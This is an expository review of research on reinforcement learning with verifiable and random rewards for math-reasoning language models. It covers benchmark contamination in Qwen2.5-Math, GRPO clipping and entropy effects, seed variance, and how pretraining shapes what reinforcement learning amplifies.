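Llama's 3.8% roughly shows what share of endings a model can get by guessing or from a few leaked questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rate on MATH-500 is 14 times as high, but it drops to zero on the two tests released after the model. This is strong evidence that the model's pre-training data included MATH-500 questions.

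The evidence that the model has memorized the answers is weaker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still produced the right answer 41.2% of the time when given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 question, but it may have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it. Wu and colleagues found coherent working in these responses, and sometimes Python code. The AIME 2024 results are harder to explain that way. The model answered four of the 30 questions correctly when given the full text, and also four when given only 40% of each, though four questions is a very small sample.

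### Arithmetic that no model had seen

Leaked questions could explain why random rewards help Qwen but not Llama, if training makes a model better at retrieving what it has memorised. Alternatively, Qwen may be better at mathematics and so gain more from any training. Wu and colleagues reasoned that, in that case, random rewards should also help Qwen on new questions, and they built a test called RandomCalculation to check.

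A program builds each problem by joining smaller expressions with a randomly chosen operation. The ingredients are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. There are 20 sets of 1,000 problems, one for each number of steps from 1 to 20. A five-step example is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365$$

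Few rollouts match such an answer to every decimal place, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost always be 0. The researchers replaced it with a score that depends on the distance between the model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the example above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998. An answer of 8600 earns 0.499, because it is more than 1 away and so loses the whole first half of the reward, but almost none of the second. An answer of 5000 earns 0.29.

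Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the 5-step and 10-step problems, with 700 for training and 300 for testing. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average reward eventually passed that of the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and incorrect majority-vote labels made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded on the longer problems. The fully inverted reward quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass its own best-of-16 score even with correct rewards.

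The researchers conclude that leaked data, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. The RandomCalculation results show that random rewards don't help Qwen on every kind of mathematics, but this benchmark differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Its problems are all long calculations with awkward decimals, its correct reward gives partial credit, and the model trained on the same kind of problem it was tested on. If random rewards work by encouraging a habit that suits competition problems, such as writing out a short program, they might fail on RandomCalculation even if no questions had leaked. A model that predicts its program's output without running it would often get the last decimals wrong.

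*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that researchers need to distinguish leaks from proficiency, because a model can be good at a task without having seen the test. The paper identifies two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, on which the models it tests do well with no sign of contamination. Tasks like these make a better comparison with MATH-500 than arithmetic that the models do poorly on.

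Wu and colleagues also compared the wording of responses before and after training. With random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation, on a scale where 1 means identical text. They take the higher similarity on MATH-500 as a sign of recall, but it could equally mean that solutions to competition problems follow a more standard pattern than long calculations do.

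### Looking for recalled answers inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined why a model that had memorised the test would score only 49.4% at first, and how wrong rewards could bring the answers out. It compared the internal workings of the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with those of a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. The paper treated questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and questions it got right both times as a control.

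They first measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. If the model gives every token in the text a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. As Qwen was trained on incorrect labels, the correct answers to MATH-500 questions became more predictable to it, while the full text became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. The researchers interpret Qwen's pattern as a growing reliance on memorised answers at the expense of general language ability.

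Yan and colleagues used activation patching to locate the change. They ran the original model, replaced the internal signals at one layer with those from the trained model, and measured how much of the higher accuracy this recovered. Each of the 28 layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Patching the feed-forward parts recovered more accuracy than patching the attention parts. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They propose that layers 18–20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt the model's internal signals to carry it.

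They tested this by putting the original feed-forward weights back into layers 18–20 of the trained model. Accuracy on the supposedly leaked questions fell from 98% to 86% for MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% for MinervaMath. Restoring layers 21–22 instead had a smaller effect, and accuracy on the control questions hardly changed.

These layers clearly matter, but several details weaken the claim that they hold a memory circuit. The researchers selected MATH-500 questions that the untrained model had got wrong, yet it scored 78% on them in this experiment, so it must have been able to solve many of them often. Training added only 20 points, and the reset removed 12 of those. The layers were also not enough on their own, since keeping the trained weights only in layers 18–22 gave 46% accuracy on the MinervaMath questions, below the untrained model's 50%. MinervaMath is also an odd choice of leaked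 test, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of each.

A more selective test gives an idea of how much of the gain depends on this mechanism. Yan and colleagues trained a detector on the signals at layer 19 and halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer whenever it flagged a question. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model answered correctly only after training, the detector flagged 79, and the intervention made 19 answers wrong. It flagged none of the AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench questions. The detector therefore separates old tests from new ones quite well, but 85% of the gained answers stayed correct. Those answers may have come from memory by another route, or not from memory at all.

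The trained models did slightly better than the original model on LiveMathBench, and they improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The benchmark's questions are newer than the model, so at least a small part of the effect of spurious rewards doesn't depend on having seen the test. Yan and colleagues attribute the gains to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

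### What is left of the original gain

Other evidence counts against leaks as a complete explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, and Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Chen and colleagues also note that none of their training datasets appears among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, though ordinary web text could still have contained copies of test questions. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved, but they think the competing studies agree that any reward can look useful on a test older than the model.

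The 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 from random rewards is weak evidence that the model got better at mathematics. The untrained model can match the final score with a different prompt, and more than half of the test questions show signs of having leaked. It is still puzzling that a reward with no information moved the model towards better responses under its default prompt, when it might just as easily have moved it towards worse ones.

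The evidence for gains from correct rewards is stronger. Their lead of 7.7 points over random rewards doesn't depend on the starting score, because Shao and colleagues tested both trained models in the same way. On MinervaMath, where the completion test found almost no leakage, the three models that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested gained 13 to 18 points. Some of that gain may still come from formatting, since Yan and colleagues also saw large gains on MinervaMath from spurious rewards. RandomCalculation gives the clearest evidence, because its questions were new and only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

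## Mathematical explanations of gains under random rewards

A short proof shows that a reward independent of the response should, on average, leave a model unchanged. Researchers trying to explain the gains under random rewards therefore look for ways in which real training departs from the proof's assumptions. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the clipping rule. Chen and colleagues reject that explanation and attribute them to the model's existing accuracy. A third group doubts that there is a consistent gain to explain.

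### Why the average push is zero

The policy gradient is the change to a model's weights that raises the expected reward fastest. For one prompt $x$ it is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes the response $y$ more likely, and the advantage $A$ sets the size and sign of the push. When a coin toss decides the rewards, $A$ is independent of $y$. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

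$$g = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Both factors are zero. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and the coin treats every rollout alike, so each has an expected advantage of zero. The second factor vanishes because probabilities must add up to 1:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

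The product is zero if either factor is zero. GRPO divides by the length of each response, which can make the second factor nonzero, but the first is still zero for any fixed probability of reward.

A model's high accuracy does not by itself explain why random rewards would improve it. Most of the rewarded responses will be correct, but Shao and colleagues point out that most of the penalised ones will be too. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct and eight of the 16 are rewarded at random. On average, six of the rewarded responses and six of the penalised ones are correct. Each rewarded response has an advantage of +1 and each penalised one −1, so the pushes on correct responses cancel on average.

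The same result appears as a special case in research on faulty verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis in which the speed of learning depends on $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the rates at which the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. A model learns when $J$ is positive and collapses when it is negative. A verifier that flips a fair coin makes each kind of error half the time, so $J$ is zero, and the analysis predicts drift without learning.

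All of this assumes that training follows the plain policy gradient. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a study of overconfidence in models trained with GRPO, notes that clipping makes training more stable when a batch is reused for several updates, but introduces bias.

### How clipping could favour common tokens

Shao and colleagues split each batch into eight updates of 128 responses, so clipping could take effect from the second update on. With their clip ratio of 0.2, a token's gradient term, $A\,\nabla_\theta\rho$, becomes zero once its probability ratio $\rho$ rises above 1.2 in a rewarded response or falls below 0.8 in a penalised one.

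The next step is to average over the coin tosses. Let $\mu$ be the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. Negative advantages contribute $-\mu$, because the overall average is zero. For groups of 16 and a fair coin, $\mu$ is about 0.48. The average push on a token is then

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

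When the probability ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, upward and downward pushes cancel as before. Above 1.2, rewarded responses no longer push the token's probability up, but penalised ones still push it down. Below 0.8, the reverse happens. With clipping, random rewards therefore push the model, on balance, back towards the probabilities it had when it generated the batch.

The clipping limits affect rare and common tokens differently. Clipping pushes a token with an old probability of 0.02 down if its probability rises above 0.024 and up if it falls below 0.016. It never pushes down a token that starts above 0.833, because the upper limit would be greater than 1. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, so clipping can only push it up, which happens if it falls below 0.68. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping concentrates probability on outputs the model was already likely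 to produce. In Qwen2.5-Math, these include code, which is correlated with correct answers.

This argument is incomplete because the lower limit also pushes the rare token's probability back up whenever it falls below 0.016. Clipping favours common tokens overall only if the upper limit has a larger effect than the lower one.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a simplified model to prove that the upper clipping limit lowers policy entropy and the lower limit raises it, provided that one token dominates the choice at each position. Under random rewards, these are the only first-order effects on entropy that remain. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards with both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell.

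A model computes probabilities from raw scores called logits, and a rare token's probability grows roughly exponentially with its logit. The token reaches the upper limit when its logit rises by 0.18, but reaches the lower limit only when its logit falls by 0.22. Random steps of equal size should therefore hit the upper limit more often.

The condition that one token dominates usually holds in trained models. Park and colleagues found that at 78% of positions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 90%. When they started from random weights, which spread probability almost evenly, entropy stayed roughly constant under random rewards.

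They also measured the effect in a single real update, this time with correct rewards. After one shared update, they copied the model and its optimiser and made the next update with neither limit, one limit or both. The upper limit lowered entropy two to three times as much as the lower limit raised it.

### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the gain, the gain should disappear when clipping is removed. Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. They deleted the clipping term from the objective, enlarged each update to use all 1,024 responses, or collected only 128 responses per step. The last two changes leave one update per batch, so clipping can't take effect.

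With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy by the familiar amount, about 21 points, and increased code use. The average probability of the tokens the model sampled also rose, as the theory predicts. Without clipping, that probability stayed about the same and accuracy did not improve robustly over 650 steps. In repeat runs with other random seeds, however, results varied enormously when the researchers deleted the clipping term, and some of those runs reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch stayed within a narrow range.

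Those steadier runs are a weaker test than they look, because they made only one update per step instead of eight. Their 650 updates equal about 81 steps of normal training, and random rewards were slow to produce gains even with clipping. Deleting the clipping term was the only way of removing clipping that kept the number of updates the same, and some runs improved in that condition. The experiment suggests that clipping makes the gain more consistent, but doesn't show that a model needs clipping to gain.

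In June 2025, Shao and colleagues conjectured that clipping explains the gains under random rewards, and left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of their February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

### Algorithms that follow the plain gradient

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, used random rewards to test the algorithms themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with GRPO and the older PPO, which both use clipping, and with two algorithms that stay closer to the true policy gradient.

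RLOO, the first of that pair, compares each response with the average of the others in its group:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group from each response's reward. For a group of $G$ responses, this gives $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the average of the other responses' rewards, or 7/8 for a group of eight. GRPO then also divides by the standard deviation and applies clipping. REBEL instead turns the problem into a regression. It takes two responses to the same prompt and adjusts the model until the difference in their log-probability changes matches the difference in their rewards, up to a scale factor.

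RLOO and REBEL left accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it under correct ones. Under random rewards, PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to the shortcuts in PPO and GRPO, and say researchers should be careful about using such results to draw conclusions about reasoning.

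The comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping, because GRPO and RLOO also scale the advantage differently. It still weakens the claim that random rewards reliably help, since a consistent bias towards useful behaviour should have improved both GRPO runs.

Their second experiment used a two-armed bandit instead of a language model. In this toy problem, a program repeatedly chooses between two options and collects a reward. Both options gave the same average reward. Training with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, did not shift the program towards either option, but training with GRPO shifted it towards the option it was more likely to choose at the start. This is good evidence that GRPO has a bias of the kind that Shao and colleagues describe, since a bandit has no pre-training data or prompts that could explain the result. The experiment does not measure how strong the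 bias is in a model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

### Is the clipping term large enough?

Chen and colleagues (December 2025; ICLR 2026) argue that the effect of clipping is very weak. They split the quantity that GRPO maximises into an unclipped part and a correction for the upper clipping limit, and derived a bound on their relative size. With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, groups of 16, responses of 4,096 tokens and clipping active on 0.1% of tokens, the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping was never active on more than 0.2% of tokens.

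The bound on the size of the clipping correction doesn't rule out a cumulative effect. Under random rewards, the unclipped pushes point in random directions and partly cancel, so after $N$ updates they have typically moved the model about $\sqrt{N}$ times as far as one push. Pushes in a constant direction would move it $N$ times as far. A constant push one-seventeenth as strong would therefore catch up after $17^2 = 289$ updates, or about 36 steps of eight updates each. The bound doesn't show that the clipping correction is anywhere near that consistent.

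Their training runs are a more direct challenge. They repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, using Shao and colleagues' settings except for the prompt. Accuracy sometimes fell in runs with clipping and often rose in runs without it, which is nearly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues reported.

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping mainly keeps training stable. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi review a study that also suggests clipping stabilises training. In that study, models were trained on partly random rewards without clipping, and restoring clipping raised the score by about 6 points.

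### Lower entropy as an explanation

Chen and colleagues disagree with Park and colleagues about the gain, but both groups find that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. This suggests another explanation, that the model improves simply because it becomes more decisive. Chen and colleagues cite two studies that trained models directly to lower their entropy and reported substantial gains without any verifier.

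Making a model more likely to give its most probable answer improves accuracy only when that answer is right. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 60% of the time. Training that makes it always give its most probable answer raises its accuracy on that problem to 100%. If it instead gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, the same training lowers its accuracy to zero.

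The experiments suggest that falling entropy is neither sufficient nor necessary for a gain. Park and colleagues found that random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, yet Llama and OLMo gained little or nothing in Shao and colleagues' experiments. In Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved while its entropy rose. When they trained the same model on past AIME problems, which are harder than the usual training set, accuracy fluctuated for 20 passes through the data with little improvement, and in one example the model converged on confident but worse answers.

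Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on correct rewards with 15 combinations of the two clipping limits. Models with higher entropy tended to solve more problems at least once in 32 attempts, but entropy again had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also explained the rise in entropy without clipping mathematically. They proved that although unclipped random pushes average zero, they can still change the expected entropy through a smaller second-order effect. For a choice between two options, expected entropy falls if the more likely option has a probability below 82.4% and rises if its probability is above that. Intuitively, when a model is already almost certain, a random change can make it much less certain but only slightly more certain.

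### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to models that are already accurate. If six of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the average reward under correct rewards is 0.75, so each correct rollout lies 0.25 above the average and the six together receive a push of 1.5. (This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) Chen and colleagues define damage as the amount by which the total push under random rewards falls short of the total under correct rewards.

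Suppose the coin flips give a 1 to five of the six correct rollouts and to neither of the wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.625, the correct rollouts together receive $5 - 6 \times 0.625 = 1.25$, and the damage is 0.25. If every flip lands the other way, one correct rollout and both wrong ones get a 1. The average reward is then 0.375, the correct rollouts together receive $1 - 6 \times 0.375 = -1.25$, and the damage is 2.75. The two outcomes are equally likely, and their average damage is 1.5.

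In general, with $n_c$ correct rollouts in a group of $G$, the damage $\Delta$ has

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

In a group of eight rollouts, expected damage falls from 2.0 when four are correct to 1.5 when six are correct and 0.88 when seven are correct. The standard deviation of the damage falls from 0.71 to 0.61 and then 0.47. This fits the training runs, where models that began near 70% accuracy had smoother curves than models that began near 50%.

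The formulas are symmetrical, however, so two correct rollouts out of eight give the same expected damage and variance as six. To explain why stronger models should do better, Chen and colleagues distinguish rewarding a wrong rollout from failing to reward a correct one. Draws with more of the first error than the second account for 3.5% of the expected damage when six rollouts are correct and 86% when two are. Chen and colleagues argue that a stronger model therefore avoids most of the harm from rewarded mistakes and is more likely to improve.

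That conclusion depends on sorting the draws by how often each error occurs. If $f$ wrong rollouts get a 1 and $g$ correct rollouts get a 0, the damage works out as

$$\Delta = \frac{n_c}{G}\,f + \frac{G-n_c}{G}\,g$$

When six of eight rollouts are correct, the coin rewards an average of one wrong rollout, causing damage of 0.75. It also fails to reward an average of three correct ones, causing damage of 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total. The two kinds of error do equal expected damage at every level of accuracy.

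A more basic difficulty is that expected damage always equals the full push towards correct answers that correct rewards would have given, so the average push is zero for strong and weak models alike. The mathematical model can explain why accurate language models fluctuate less, but not why they should improve. It also can't explain why two checkpoints in *Probe with Participation Trophies* responded differently to identical rollouts and rewards.

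The experiments behind the proposal show that random rewards can help some models outside the Qwen-Math family. With clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved on MATH-500 about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also made steady early gains when trained on past AIME problems, as did QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from the developers of Qwen. However, the MATH-500 results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B do not rule out leaked questions as a cause, because Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and the model it was distilled from show contamination on that benchmark.

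### Conflicting results and the luck of single runs

Three groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and got different results. The settings for Oertell and colleagues' runs come from a comparison by Chen and colleagues.

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
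| Responses per update | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| GRPO with clipping | Consistent gains | Up or down, depending on the seed | Some runs declined |
| Without clipping | No gain on average, but some runs improved | Flat, using RLOO and REBEL | Runs often improved |

Oertell and colleagues' runs differ most from the others. They used smaller batches, which made each update noisier, and a lower learning rate, which made each update smaller. They also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, although the model can handle 4,096, and this could change how often it reaches an answer.

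The other two groups' results are harder to reconcile because their settings were nearly the same. Chen and colleagues say that Shao and colleagues' prompt left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues report using Qwen's default prompt, which contains that instruction. The wording or placement may still have differed, and this model's accuracy depends heavily on its prompt. Such a difference could explain the conflicting results, but this remains a guess without a run that changes only the prompt.

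Chance could account for much of the disagreement. The zero-gradient proof applies to the average over all possible sequences of coin tosses, but a training run uses only one. Over 300 steps of eight updates each, random pushes typically move a model about $\sqrt{2400}$, or 49, times as far as a single push. A single run can therefore change a model substantially even if the average push is exactly zero.

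Average accuracy can change even when the average push on the model is zero. Suppose a model is equally likely to drift in two opposite directions, one raising accuracy by 20 points and the other lowering it by 5. The average gain is 7.5 points, even though the average movement is zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could have a similar imbalance, since its default prompt keeps its accuracy well below what it can achieve. If so, random rewards could help it on average even without clipping. Oertell and colleagues expect a flat average curve, but this holds only while the changes to the model stay small.

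Researchers need many seeds to distinguish a real average gain from a few lucky runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* includes a set of 16 runs that began from an OLMo-2 checkpoint with an accuracy of 13.5%. The best run reached 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points, and the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. Because one result is so far from the rest, the standard error of the average is at least 4 points, so even 16 runs do not clearly establish that the average gain was above zero.

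## Experiments that vary the starting model and the training prompts

Many explanations of RLVR's effects depend on what the model learned before RLVR. Comparing released models is a poor way to test these explanations, partly because Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code they trained it on. Several groups have therefore changed the starting model or the training prompts and kept the rest of the procedure as constant as they could.

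### Training small models on known data

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on mixtures of public data. Most mixtures combined ordinary mathematical text with one or more collections of solved problems. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in code, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in words. Each collection has a recognisable style, so the researchers could tell which collection a response imitated. They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

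A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections at first wrote in all three styles. Within one pass through the GSM8K problems, it was writing almost entirely in the TinyGSM style, and most of its accuracy gain came during that switch. Models trained on the other mixtures also ended with one dominant style. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model still wrote some solutions in words and reached about the same final accuracy.

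Shao and colleagues could only guess where Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing code came from. Reinforcement learning amplified the habit in these small models, where its source is known.

A simple calculation suggests which style should win. Suppose a model uses one style with probability $p$ and accuracy $a$, and another style the rest of the time with accuracy $b$. If a single score $z$ controls the choice, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the average reward $J$ changes with $z$ as follows:

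$$J = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(a-b)$$

The sign depends only on which style is more accurate, so a rare but more accurate style should still take over. This happened in a model whose data included four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. It began with 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM style, and ended up using TinyGSM. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and finished with lower accuracy than the four-copy model. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of the training.

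The model's size also affected which style won. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same three collections as the first small one, came to favour solutions in words, even though that was its rarest style at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. The calculation probably fails here because it treats accuracy as fixed. Training also makes each style more accurate, and the larger model may have had more to gain from solutions in words. So even when the rewards are correct, the style that is most common or most accurate at the start may not win.

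Models also improved without switching styles. A model previously trained only on TinyGSM still became more accurate, and its code followed that collection's conventions more closely. Some of the larger models' gains also carried over to harder problems. After training on GSM8K, the three larger models whose earlier data included OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 points on MATH-500, and the two without it gained 4 to 5. OpenMathInstruct2 contains problems modelled on MATH, so the benefit of training on easy problems depended on the model's earlier training on harder ones.

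### Teaching a model to check its work

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why Qwen2.5-3B improves more than Llama-3.2-3B under identical training. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

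Before reinforcement learning, Qwen's responses showed four habits more often than Llama's: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. To test whether these habits caused Qwen's larger improvement, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to demonstrate them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning.

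The researchers also tested whether the example solutions helped Llama in other ways, such as by showing it right answers or encouraging longer responses. Examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, while replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at 30–35%. Wrong examples can work because the verifier checks correctness later. Llama seems to have lacked a way of searching that would produce enough correct answers for the verifier to reward.

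In a model that had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. But when the examples combined backtracking with only one of those other two, the model kept that habit. Which habits a reward reinforces therefore depends partly on what else the model can do.

Gandhi and colleagues also ran an experiment with general mathematical text, to avoid teaching the habits through Countdown itself. They selected web documents in which the habits were common and others that contained almost none. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same question-and-answer format, at 8.3 million tokens each. Llama matched Qwen after extra pre-training on the first set but improved little after the second. The two sets may still have differed in subject or difficulty, but comparing them is much closer to a controlled comparison than comparing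 Qwen with Llama.

The researchers say the habits are necessary for this kind of improvement. Their experiments show more clearly that supplying the habits was enough to help Llama on one game, where trying many combinations is a good strategy. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks and just tried one combination after another, so writing out the checks may matter mostly at the beginning.

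### Setting the chance of success in advance

Clay and colleagues controlled the starting point more directly. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to make an exact film quotation more likely (the boosted copy) and another to make it almost impossible. They then trained all the copies, including an unmodified one, with a reward that was zero unless the quotation appeared in full. The table shows how often the unmodified and boosted copies produced the quotation.

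| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Boosted, before | Boosted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Every suppressed copy stayed at zero. When each attempt has a 3.52% chance of success, about 25% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success to reinforce, compared with about 4% when the chance is 0.48%.

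Clay and colleagues present this as support for the coverage principle, which Fan Chen, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025. As Clay and colleagues describe the principle, pre-training prepares a model for later training mainly by giving good responses a non-negligible probability. A model's average error in predicting text doesn't show how much probability good responses get, so it can be a poor guide to how well pre-training has prepared the model.

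A reward for partial success can help when complete successes are rare. Clay and colleagues scored responses by how closely they matched the quotation, letter by letter. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%. Qwen3-8B, which had never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts, stayed at zero.

They repeated the experiment on a single AIME problem, where the task is to count the pairs of whole numbers $x$ and $y$ from −100 to 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factorises into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so the solutions lie on two lines. One line contains 67 pairs and the other 51. Both include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

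The sparse reward depended only on whether the answer was 117. For the dense reward, a second language model judged whether a response had completed five steps of the solution, such as finding the two lines and subtracting the shared pair. Each step earned between 0.05 and 0.25, with later steps worth more. The correct answer earned 1. An answer of 118, which results from forgetting to subtract the shared pair, earned 0.6. Responses lost credit for repeating themselves or leaving the answer unboxed.

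| Copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unmodified model's result with the dense reward shows that it could learn to solve the problem reliably, although the sparse reward had failed to teach it to. Clay and colleagues make the stronger claim that dense rewards can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. But this model already solved the problem in about five of 128 attempts. The researchers also built the reward from known steps of the solution and anticipated the most likely mistake, so the reward contained much of the information in a worked answer. Because they trained and tested on the same problem, the result can't show whether the model learned a method that works on other equations.

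The suppressed copy never gave the right answer, yet its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, which is what a response earns for completing all five steps and then giving a wrong answer, or for just answering 118. The model may have relearned most of the solution while still avoiding the number that fine-tuning had trained it not to give.

Training can have very different results even when the starting probabilities are similar. Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% on the quotation and reached 99.9% with a sparse reward, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began at 3.9% on the AIME problem and reached only 10.2%. A short fixed sentence is probably easier to reinforce than a long derivation, because many of the rewarded tokens in a derivation have little to do with success.

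### One model at different points in its training

Fine-tuning a model to raise or suppress one behaviour is artificial. *Probe with Participation Trophies* instead used saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which let the researchers compare the same model at different stages of training. They used templates to generate 800 arithmetic word problems for training and 200 for testing, then trained each checkpoint for 500 steps with either correct or coin-toss rewards.

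The researchers describe three stages. The model was "dormant" after 34 billion tokens of pre-training, when correct and random rewards each raised its score by less than a point on average. It was "receptive" by the end of pre-training, at 3,896 billion tokens, when correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. It was "autodidactic", or self-taught, after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, when random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

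The difference between dormant and receptive checkpoints is well supported, but you can't tell them apart by their scores before reinforcement learning. The checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5%. After training with correct rewards, four runs from the earlier checkpoint averaged 5.3%, and four from the later one averaged 31.1%. When a model becomes receptive also depends on the task. On a test of looking up invented facts in the prompt, the checkpoint at 462 billion tokens already reached 97% with correct rewards.

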